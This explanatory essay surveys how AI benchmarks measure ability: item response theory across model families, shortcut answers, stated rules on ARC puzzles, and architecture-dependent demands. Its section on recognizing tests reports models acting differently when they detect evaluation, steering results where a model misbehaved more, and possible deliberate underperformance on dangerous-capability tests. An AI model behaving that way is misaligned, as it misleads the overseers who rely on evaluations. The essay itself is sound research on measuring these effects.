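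Zheng and Yang's study has the same limitation. They identified families by looking for names such as "llama" in a model's label, and warn that differences between families may reflect a mix of architecture, training, data and the habits of the people who uploaded the models. Because Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models are mostly transformers, these studies test the effects of lineage and training much more than those of architecture.

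### Thousands of models from a few ancestors

Many of the 4,287 models in the sample are adaptations of a few base models, so they are not independent, and the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Some developers train a base model further on their own data, some merge several models into one, and others store the parameters less precisely to save memory. The adapted models tend to inherit the strengths and weaknesses of the originals.

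Counting adaptations of the same base model as separate entries can produce a common factor even when the underlying abilities are unrelated. Suppose four base models have two abilities, each either low (0) or high (1), in the combinations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two abilities are uncorrelated. If other developers then upload six adaptations of the last model, all with the same abilities, the correlation across the ten entries rises to 0.375, although nobody has created a model with a new combination of abilities.

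Duplicates also make results look more certain than they are, just as repeated runs of one chatbot do. Hardy and colleagues allowed for similarities among models from the same contributor in a later part of their analysis. Zheng and Yang used at most five models per family from each account to estimate DIF, and only one of those five in the rankings. They also repeated the analysis without models whose names suggested merging or similar processing, and then leaving out one family at a time. The four benchmarks with extra reversals still showed them every time.

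But two accounts may adapt the same Llama base model and end up in different halves of the data. If that base model is unusually good at some question, both halves will show it. The agreement between the halves therefore shows that the patterns don't come from a few uploaders, but a new generation of Llama might not share them. A stronger test would keep all models adapted from the same base model in the same half, though this would leave only a handful of independent base models in each family.

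The leaderboard also includes only models that people chose to submit, and Hardy and colleagues' data end in March 2025, so today's strongest models are missing.

### Can item response theory handle this kind of data?

Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT) for tests with many test-takers and relatively few items, whereas AI data often cover relatively few models and many items. Krumdick and colleagues collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The models' abilities also may not follow the normal distribution that IRT usually assumes. They can cluster because developers release models in a few standard sizes, which others then adapt. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) also notes that the assumption does not always hold, and proposes estimating abilities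 and item properties with a neural network instead.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these differences matter. They simulated answers using realistic abilities and item properties from six benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They then tried to recover those values with four kinds of estimation tool, including a neural network of the type just mentioned, across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but they could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

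*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that, in simulations, py-irt, a fast program for fitting item response theory models, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives. The researchers therefore left it out of their analysis of real benchmarks, which included leaderboard data from 2,211 language models.

Gaps in ability between clusters of models are easy to overlook. Suppose that 30 small models have an ability of −2 and 30 large ones have an ability of 2, with none in between. Two questions have difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5, and both have a discrimination of 3. Almost every small model will fail each question and almost every large one will succeed, with an average of about one exception per question in every three such data sets. The answers therefore provide almost no information about which question is harder. If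 a single question instead had a difficulty of −0.5 for one family and 0.5 for another, a DIF check would probably miss the difference, although a model with an ability of 0 would have an 82% chance of success in the first family and an 18% chance in the second.

Despite these problems, IRT may still rank models with very different abilities correctly, even when its estimates for individual questions are poor. A DIF check depends directly on those estimates, so it needs more models and a better spread of abilities within each family. Zheng and Yang's profiles did not rely on the assumption of a bell curve, but the effects were smaller under a different method, which shows that the choice of estimator still matters.

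### The same questions in different languages

A translated benchmark offers another way to study invariance, because the same models can answer every version. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 math word problems in 11 languages. They also tested 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They estimated each question's difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameter (the chance that a very weak model would get it right) separately for each language.

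On the math problems, the average correlation between two languages was about 0.50 for difficulty, 0.35 for guessing and only 0.10 for discrimination. A question that clearly separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Swahili. Since discrimination corresponds to a factor loading, its low correlation is evidence against metric invariance between the language versions.

With only about 100 models, estimation error could also have produced low correlations. Dhar and colleagues used py-irt only for the simplest version of IRT, for which a second method gave very similar results. For the versions with discrimination, they switched methods because py-irt's built-in assumptions influenced the estimates more than the data did. They also split the models in half and re-estimated the properties in each half. Within a language, the two sets of estimates agreed strongly, so estimation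 error is unlikely to fully explain the low correlations.

Difficulty was more stable, but not for every pair of languages or every question. The correlation in difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian and 0.19 between French and Telugu. When the researchers ranked the 250 math problems by difficulty in each language, the standard deviation of a problem's rank across languages averaged about 48 places, compared with about 72 for random rankings. It was below 3 for some problems and above 90 for others. In MMLU, science and medical questions kept their difficulty order better than questions from the humanities, business and other fields, perhaps because their content depends less on language.

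Dhar and colleagues then checked for DIF between English and each of the other languages, using the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchor items. They found that translation changed particular questions, beyond any general difference between the languages. But if reading Telugu made every math problem harder by the same amount, the ranks would stay the same, and the models would just look worse at math in Telugu.

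## How can an AI system pass a test without the ability being tested?

A benchmark question may favor one family of models because those models have an easier way to answer it. The statistics that flag such a question don't show how any model answered it, so researchers have to change the test to find out, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans.

Suppose a multiple-choice version of the warehouse test asks which of four plans would work. If its writers took more care over the right plans than the wrong ones, the right plan may usually be the longest. A model that always picks the longest plan would then do well because of a surface feature of the items. Another model may adapt a remembered answer, like the recaller in the first example. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* calls this "approximate retrieval", a term it takes from Subbarao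 Kambhampati. The setting can also provide a clue, because a puzzle that is obviously part of a test almost certainly has a solution, which nobody could assume in a real warehouse.

A system that uses a shortcut may still have the ability, as the monkeys that switched from memorizing to matching showed, but the shortcut can make its score misleading. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that sometimes identified objects more accurately than people but failed on images with changes too small for people to notice. These classifiers seem to have relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

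### Predicting answers from word counts

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tested whether surface features of the questions could predict the right answers in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects such as legal reasoning, moral judgment and causation. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. Most of the features were words and pairs of neighboring words, and others were measures of readability and vocabulary. Logistic regression can't reason about law or morality, so if it does well on a benchmark, many of the questions must be answerable without that reasoning.

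For each benchmark, they fitted the weights on some of the questions, chose the best settings using others, and measured success on the rest. The benchmarks had between two and seven possible answers, so plain accuracy would have been hard to compare. They therefore used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the program's accuracy and $P_e$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. If guessing gets 50% right and the program gets 80%, kappa is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. On two of them, Corporate Lobbying and the spatial reasoning benchmark SpaceNLI, it was above 0.6. These were not simply easy benchmarks, since language models did about as well on the predictable benchmarks as on the others.

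This shows that the shortcuts exist, but not that language models use them. The program learned its weights from correct answers to the same benchmark. A language model that has never trained on that benchmark or anything like it has no obvious way to have learned which words go with which answer.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also examined the results of 44 language models from 11 families. They compared each model's accuracy on questions the simple program got right with its accuracy on those the program got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions the program got right, though the evidence was only moderate (p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 after correcting for the number of families). The evidence was weaker for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, and there was little or none for the other five families.

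The researchers say this isn't conclusive, because the predictable questions could be easier. They doubt that explanation, since only some families showed the pattern. But that is a weak reason, because they had 18 models from OpenAI and only two from many of the other families, so they could easily have missed the same effect in those families.

An experiment that changes the suspected cue gives stronger evidence. Niven and Kao ran one in 2019 on BERT, an early language model from Google. On a test about arguments, BERT had learned to use words such as "not" to pick the right answer. When Niven and Kao rewrote the items to make these cues misleading, BERT's accuracy was poor.

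### Right answers from unintended rules

More recent studies have asked models to explain their answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

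They asked three reasoning models for both the new grid and the rule in words. The models received the grids as numbers, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a color. For comparison, the researchers used answers from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as pictures. They sorted the rules into three categories. An intended rule captures the concept behind the puzzle, an unintended rule fits the examples but misses the concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids:

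| Respondents | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

If we leave out the rules that the researchers couldn't classify, the share of people's rules that were the intended ones rises to 91%. The figures of about 90% for people and about 70% for models come from this calculation. On this basis, o3 loses its small lead in accuracy, since it gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on about 55% of the puzzles, compared with about two-thirds for people.

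Many of the unintended rules treated the color codes as quantities. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by color code, and remove the first two. This fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least common color codes and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

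Other rules relied on something that usually goes with the concept rather than the concept itself. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose color filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so they would not have exposed the shortcut. In a puzzle with only two plausible answers, o3 gave a rule that would be right about half the time by chance.

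Beger and colleagues don't consider unintended rules to be mistakes. Such a rule fits the examples, but it will fail on some new puzzles, such as one where the bottom shape is also the densest. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would find the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colors. People looking at colors can't sort them by code, so some of the gap between people and models may come from the format.

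In a small follow-up, the team replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles, on which ConceptARC is modeled, with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. Some of its success therefore seems to depend on the digits, perhaps because it had trained on ARC puzzles in that form. But the symbols may also be harder to work with.

### Does a stated rule reveal the rule used?

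A model could solve a puzzle in one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model had produced, and with number inputs the two matched in 92% to 98% of cases. A match is good evidence that the model used the stated rule when the grid is wrong, because few rules would lead to that exact mistake. It is weaker evidence when the grid is right, since the intended rule and an unintended one may both predict the correct grid.

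The stated rules also varied between runs. The researchers gave each model 48 of the test grids three times. A model's three rules for a grid fell into the same category only about 55% of the time, although o3 was either right all three times or wrong all three times on 81% of the grids. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to how a model usually solves a puzzle. Mitchell, who worked on the study, calls stated rules only a first approximation to an explanation.

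A later benchmark makes the stated rule easier to check. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write the rule for each of 400 ARC puzzles as a program. The models also had to use the rule in four other ways:

- judge whether pairs of grids followed it
- create a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backward from a finished grid

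When the program was correct but the model's answer to another task was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Most of these mistakes therefore didn't come from consistently applying the rule the model had written down. But each task was a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time and may have settled on a different one.

The five models solved between 63% and 89% of the standard puzzles, but they passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an 80% chance on each of five independent tasks would pass all of them only 33% of the time. The order of the models also changed. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer standard puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tasks almost twice as often (39% against 21%). The study didn't test people on the five tasks, so it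 can't show that this inconsistency is specific to models.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) instead tested each rule on more grids. It used 1,600 new puzzles about ConceptARC's concepts, each with ten test grids, because a rule that works by luck on one grid is unlikely to work on all ten. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Some of these failures could be slips. A model that knew every rule but made a mistake on 14% of grids would also solve all ten only about 22% of the time, but its overall accuracy would be 86%, well above Qwen's 63%.

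The eight language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. Recall of the old puzzles could explain the gap, but the new ones may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the answer is a set of stripes drawn over the original grid, which may be an unfamiliar format. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets.

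Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity as the models read the examples. In Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, tended to produce more similar activity than two that required different operations. This was true in up to 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance, and nearly as often among puzzles that looked alike. So the model does seem to represent something more abstract than the look of the grids, but the researchers haven't shown that it uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

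### Can GPT-4o work out an order?

Rane and colleagues drew five principles from research on animals for testing language models:

- Look for other explanations of a success, and design control conditions that could prove you wrong.
- Check that the result survives changes in the materials.
- Study how the subject fails, as well as how often.
- Keep claims about behavior separate from claims about the process behind it.
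- Adapt the test to the subject, while noting the subject's limits.

They suggest the label "functional" for the fourth principle. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults know what the pups have yet to learn.

To try out the principles, they tested GPT-4o on *transitive inference*, working out from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. In the longer written tasks, the prompt gave the order of six neighboring pairs from a chain of seven items, then asked about every possible pair. One version used animals in their true order of size. Others reversed that order, so that a mouse might be bigger than an elephant, or replaced the animals with random strings of characters.

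The last task used trial and error, as experiments with animals do. GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and was told only whether its choice was correct. It saw each of six neighboring pairs ten times and learned them within about five trials. The researchers then tested it on new pairs, such as the second word and the sixth. They left out the first word, which had always been right, and the last, which had always been wrong, because GPT-4o could have answered pairs containing either one without working out an order.

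| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chains | 100% |
| Seven animals, true order | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals, reversed order | 78% |
| Seven words, trial and error | 40% (about chance) |

The fall from 97% to 78% suggests that GPT-4o relied partly on what it already knew about animals. A test that used only the true order would have counted some recalled facts as inferences. But GPT-4o couldn't have known an order for random strings, so the 92% is evidence that it can make these inferences when the comparisons are in the prompt.

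GPT-4o's errors on the written tasks followed patterns also seen in people and animals. It did better on the given pairs near the start and at the very end of the chain than on those in the middle. It also did better on items further apart, as people, pigeons and macaques do. These similarities are a reason to look for a similar process in GPT-4o, but they don't show that it has one.

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference. The trial-and-error result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If one word beats a second and the second beats a third, the first doesn't necessarily beat the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4o had to assume that the words formed a ranking, and it may have failed because it didn't make that assumption rather than because it couldn't make the inference. Success would have been ambiguous too, because some models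 of simple associative learning can reproduce transitive inference in animals.

### Recognizing a test

In tests of good behavior, one of the most important cues is that the situation looks like a test. A model that recognizes this might behave better than it would with real users, so the test would measure how it behaves when observed. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

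In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model whether each transcript was a test. For each model, they selected the most effective ways of asking, up to five, and scored a transcript by the share of answers that called it a test. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

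This measurement has some of the same problems as the tests described earlier. The questions that worked best for one model could work poorly for another, and using a single fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Who wrote a transcript also provided a shortcut, and every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The mix of transcripts helped too, since ordinary chats made up 76% of the tests but 56% of the real use. From these figures, a program that called every chat a test and everything else real would score 0.60. Li and colleagues partly corrected for who wrote the transcripts, which brought the scores closer to those from a cleaner comparison.

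A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, and if it does, it may not act differently. Li and colleagues did not measure either possibility. Studies that did measure them have had conflicting results, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of models with public weights and found little effect on their benchmark behavior. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mentioned a test tended to behave more safely, and that such remarks caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions.

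Remarks in a model's reasoning about being tested are an incomplete measure, since a model may recognize a test without writing that it does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests but says that models were probably sometimes aware without revealing it. Asking the model afterward doesn't solve the problem, because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognized the test while it was responding.

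Researchers with access to a model's internals can try *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that the size and direction of steering's effect on safety-related behavior varied between models.

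### Why the same safety test can mean different things

Suppose three models each break a safety rule in 20% of real tasks. Model A recognizes 80% of the test scenarios and never breaks the rule in those. Model B behaves the same way but recognizes only 10%. Model C recognizes 80%, as A does, but breaks the rule in 30% of the scenarios it recognizes, perhaps because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Their rates of rule-breaking on the test will be:

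- **Model A:** $0.2 \times 20\% = 4\%$
- **Model B:** $0.9 \times 20\% = 18\%$
- **Model C:** $0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 28\%$

The models are equally safe in real use, but a developer with a 5% limit would release only model A. Measurement invariance fails here because respondents who are equal on the construct get different scores. Checking for differential item functioning wouldn't reveal this if each model recognized all the scenarios equally often, because no scenario would stand out.

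To correct the scores, the developer would need to know how often each model recognizes a scenario and how much recognition changes its behavior. The EvalDetectBench scores aren't enough to make this correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues in which recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. It also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

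The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities. A model that recognizes such a test might deliberately do badly on it, and the developer would then underestimate what the model can do.

### What does each control rule out?

Each control in these studies addresses a particular shortcut:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers from word counts | Simple word cues, if the prediction fails | Other cues, and whether models use the ones it finds |
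| Changing a suspected cue but not the answer | Reliance on that cue | Reliance on other cues |
| Writing new items | Recall of the exact items | Adapting answers to similar items |
| Testing one rule many times | Rules that worked by luck | Rules that work on every item of that kind |
| Asking for the rule | Little by itself, but it suggests which shortcuts to test | Whether the model used the rule it stated |
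| Steering a model away from recognizing tests | Good behavior that depends on recognition | Side effects of the steering |

New items are a stronger control when they make remembered answers wrong. Lewis and Mitchell did this with letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They changed the order of the alphabet, or replaced its letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Approximate retrieval could explain this, because most text uses the ordinary alphabet. The models might also have had trouble keeping track of the new order.

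One system may use a shortcut that another does not. The shortcut may be unavailable to the other system, as with people who see colors instead of codes, or the other system may not have learned it. Training data probably matters a great deal, since a model can recall only what it has seen. Systems that could use the same shortcut may also differ in how often they do. On ConceptARC, 21% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended rule, compared with 9.5% of Claude's. About half of the rhesus monkeys described earlier memorized answers, while the rest learned to match.

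Researchers therefore have to repeat the controls on each new system, and may need to design new ones. Replacing digits with symbols is a sensible check on a model that reads grids as numbers, but it would be useless for one that reads them as images and judges shapes by their density. None of these studies was designed to compare architectures, so it isn't known whether a state space model or a diffusion language model would learn the same shortcuts as a transformer trained on the same text.

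## How does a system's design change what a test demands of it?

Two systems that use no shortcuts may still face different tasks when they receive the same item. A grid puzzle can be a picture to a person and a string of digits to a language model. One model can look back at a long list, while another has to remember it. Animal researchers face a similar problem with contextual variables such as eyesight and hunger. With AI systems, though, the cause is often a known feature of the design, so researchers can sometimes predict which items will be hard.

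They also have to decide whether the extra demand is part of the construct. According to Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, an auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. An experiment can show that a demand lowers performance, but whether it is independent of the ability depends on what the test is for, as it did with reading in the arithmetic word problem.

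### Looking up a number in a long list

Suppose a model reads a phone book with 1,850 names and numbers, then a question asking for one person's number. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) uses a test like this, with an input of about 32,000 tokens.

A transformer keeps a record of every token it has read. When it reaches the question, it compares the name with all the earlier tokens, gives most weight to the matching entry, and copies the number next to it. A longer list takes up more memory, but each entry stays available. A state space model has only a running summary of the list when it reads the question. Nothing in the list showed which name would matter, so the summary would have to contain all 1,850 numbers for the model to be sure of answering correctly.

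If each number has seven random digits, storing them takes at least

$$1850 \times \log_2(10^7) \approx 43{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

A summary of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ lists, so a model will get some numbers wrong if its summary has too few bits to distinguish all possible phone books of a given length. A bigger summary would solve the problem for that length, but not for a long enough phone book.

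Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a similar result for copying text. A two-layer transformer can copy extremely long strings, while any model with a fixed-size summary fails once the string is too long for the summary to hold. Transformers also did much better in the paper's experiments, both among models trained to copy and among existing language models. According to a summary by Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers*, the transformers learned to copy with about a hundredth as much training data as Mamba, a well-known state space model. The existing transformers copied better even when the two designs predicted ordinary text about equally well.

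*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) found the same weakness in other designs that don't keep a full record. It tested models on finding an out-of-place string in a passage of up to 128,000 tokens. The transformer with full attention, which can use every earlier token, did far better than all the alternatives, including the paper's own method. All the models had 3 billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap.

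Many developers now combine the two designs. Koledoye and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Waleffe and others in which pure Mamba models with 8 billion parameters fell behind transformers on recall, but hybrids caught up when only 7% to 8% of their layers used attention. In *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture*, hybrids with state space layers were better overall than pure transformers at retrieving information from long text, though transformers were strong at some versions of the task. So a model that contains state space layers won't necessarily have poor recall.

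Comparisons of finished models are harder to interpret. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (Mitra, Karami and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with about 1.5 billion parameters each. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark where guessing would score 25%, the transformer Qwen2.5 scored 61.1% and the state space model Mamba-2 scored 36.3%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common false beliefs, Qwen2.5 scored 47.1%, Mamba-2 36.1% and the hybrid Falcon-H1 49.4%.

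Mamba-2 may have learned fewer facts, so these gaps are not good evidence of differences in memory for long text. Most MMLU questions ask for facts that aren't in the prompt, and the three models came from different developers who trained them differently.

Whether recall belongs to the construct depends on the test. A law firm that wants a model to find a clause in a long contract wants to measure recall itself. In the warehouse test, the length of the descriptions is only an obstacle, and examiners could shorten them without changing the puzzles. In a lookup task, they could also put the question first, so that a state space model would need to store only one number. If either change helps the state space model much more than the transformer, memory was probably holding that model back.

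### Keeping track of changes

Some tasks favor the running summary. Suppose a program sets $a$ to 37, $b$ to 10 and $c$ to 9, then swaps $a$ with $b$, and then $b$ with $c$. Now $c$ is 37, although no line sets it to 37. To find that value, a system has to follow the swaps in order.

A *recurrent* model, which updates a fixed-size summary as it reads, can follow a chain of swaps by changing the summary after each line. A transformer can look back at every line, but it passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer immediately, it has only that many successive steps to work through a chain that may contain thousands of swaps. Writing down intermediate results gives it more steps.

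*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests this with StateBench, a set of problems at four levels of difficulty. The researchers trained small models of several designs directly on problems with 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000. The recurrent design was Gated DeltaNet, which, like a state space model, keeps a fixed-size summary.

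| What happens to the variables | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Set once and never changed | Good at trained lengths, worse on much longer problems | Near-perfect at every length |
| Overwritten with new values | Good at trained lengths, worse on much longer problems | Near-perfect at every length |
| Changed by arithmetic, such as adding 5 to $x$ | Worse on much longer problems | Near-perfect at every length |
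| Swapped with one another | Not fully learned even at trained lengths | Learned at trained lengths, worse beyond them |

Hybrids of the two designs performed much like Gated DeltaNet. All the models had 275 million parameters and were trained on the same kind of data, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence that architecture matters.

The advantage largely disappeared in models trained on ordinary text. Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid version trained on the same dataset both did well when variables never changed, and got about 90% right when new values replaced old ones. When values were swapped, both performed at chance at every length, which shows that a model won't necessarily learn a solution its design makes possible.

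Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, also did well on the first two levels. On the other two levels, their accuracy fell to around chance once the problems reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Recall and state tracking can therefore favor different systems, so the mix of items in a test can determine which system looks more able. Suppose a test has 50 phone-book items and 50 swapping items. A transformer solves 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second, and a recurrent model does the reverse. Both score 70%. With 80 phone-book items and 20 swapping items, the transformer would score 82% and the recurrent model 58%.

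A hybrid model that combines attention and recurrence might not score between the two pure designs. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes attention as retrieving information and the recurrent part as tracking changes. It also describes a proof from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) that, under simplified assumptions, a hybrid can solve problems that neither pure design can. One task in the *Olmo Hybrid* experiments combines tracking and retrieval by having the model follow a series of swaps and then look something up.

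State tracking is often part of the construct a test is meant to measure. StateBench took Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final result. Many functions were as sensitive as the harder StateBench problems, so a model that can't track such changes probably doesn't fully understand the code. Tracking also seems to be part of planning in the warehouse, because a planner has to know where the boxes will be after several moves. But if the real warehouse system would display the new layout after every move, a test that hid the layout would require tracking that the job doesn't.

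### Filling in text in a different order

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9-by-9 grid in which each row, column and 3-by-3 box must contain every digit from 1 to 9. A model that writes from left to right has to fill the top row first, even if the easiest cells to solve are at the bottom, and it can't go back to change a digit. It can avoid both problems by working out the solution first and then copying it, but only if it has room to do so.

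A diffusion language model can start with every unsolved cell blank. On each pass, it predicts all the missing digits, keeps some, often those with the highest probabilities, and leaves the rest for later passes. It can therefore fill in the easy cells first. As a compromise, *block diffusion* models write blocks of text from left to right but use diffusion within each block.

*Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares several diffusion language models with Qwen3, a family of transformers that write from left to right. The results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters include GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

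| Model | Writing order | Sudoku | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Left to right | 8% | 87% | 63% | 75% | 75% |
| Dream | Full diffusion | 75% | 78% | 58% | 72% | 74% |
| LLaDA | Full diffusion | 46% | 65% | 34% | 66% | 71% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Block diffusion | 28% | 82% | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| Fast-dLLM | Block diffusion | 1% | 83% | 70% | 68% | 31% |

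The Sudoku results are what we would expect if writing order matters. The two full diffusion models did best, and the block diffusion models did worse. The models differ too little in size to explain the 67-percentage-point gap between Dream and Qwen3-8B.

Training could explain part of the gap. Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5, an older transformer, and retrained it for diffusion, while LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch on different data. Both models use full diffusion, yet their Sudoku scores differ by 29 points. Smaller gaps elsewhere in the table are even harder to attribute to writing order. On HumanEval, for example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 72%, about 9 points more than the larger Qwen model.

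Test conditions are also hard to equalize. Bertolani and colleagues report each model's score at its best settings, and diffusion models have more settings to adjust, such as the number of passes. Dream and LLaDA did badly at math and programming with few passes, and used far more computation with many. When computation was measured on GSM8K, Dream needed about 1,200 times as much as Qwen3-8B. A tester could give two models the same number of passes, the same time or the same amount of computation, and each choice would produce a different comparison.

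Some models repeat their internal processing before they answer, and the number of rounds can affect the answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe how one such model, Huginn, handled a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big to fit. After a few rounds, the model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more rounds it correctly favored "glow sticks". A test that allowed only a few rounds would have missed an ability the model had.

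Even scoring can depend on the design. In HellaSwag, examiners usually compare the probabilities a model gives to four possible endings. A left-to-right model provides these directly, one token at a time. For Dream and LLaDA, the researchers had to estimate them by random sampling. For Fast-dLLM, they hid the whole ending and scored it in a single pass, so the model couldn't use the beginning of an ending to predict the rest. This might be why Fast-dLLM scored only 31%, when guessing would get 25%. But another diffusion model, SDLM, got 70% with the same scoring method.

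Bertolani and colleagues also compared small models trained on the same text. A left-to-right model predicted new text best, with a *perplexity* of 21 (lower is better), compared with 24 to 37 for the diffusion models. This comparison controls for training data, but left-to-right models train on this kind of prediction. The comparison also can't show whether writing order explains the Sudoku results.

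In a test of logical reasoning, having to write the cells in reading order is an auxiliary demand. Examiners could let every model answer in any order, such as by naming a cell and then its digit. If Qwen3 then caught up with Dream, the required order had probably held it back. In live interpreting, by contrast, a listener needs the first words first, so producing them in order is part of the ability being tested.

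### Numbers in pieces

Language models receive numbers as tokens, which may contain several digits. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, while a long number is split into several. Voudouris and colleagues think this tokenization is often why models fail at arithmetic with large numbers.

Suppose a language model splits numbers into tokens of up to three digits, starting from the left. In $1234567 + 89$, the first number becomes 123, 456 and 7, and the second stays whole as 89. The model has to add the 7 to the 9, but the 7 is a token by itself while the 9 shares one with the 8. If the model split numbers from the right, the first would become 1, 234 and 567. It could then add 567 and 89 to get 656, giving 1,234,656. Voudouris and colleagues report that language models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce tokenization problems like this one.

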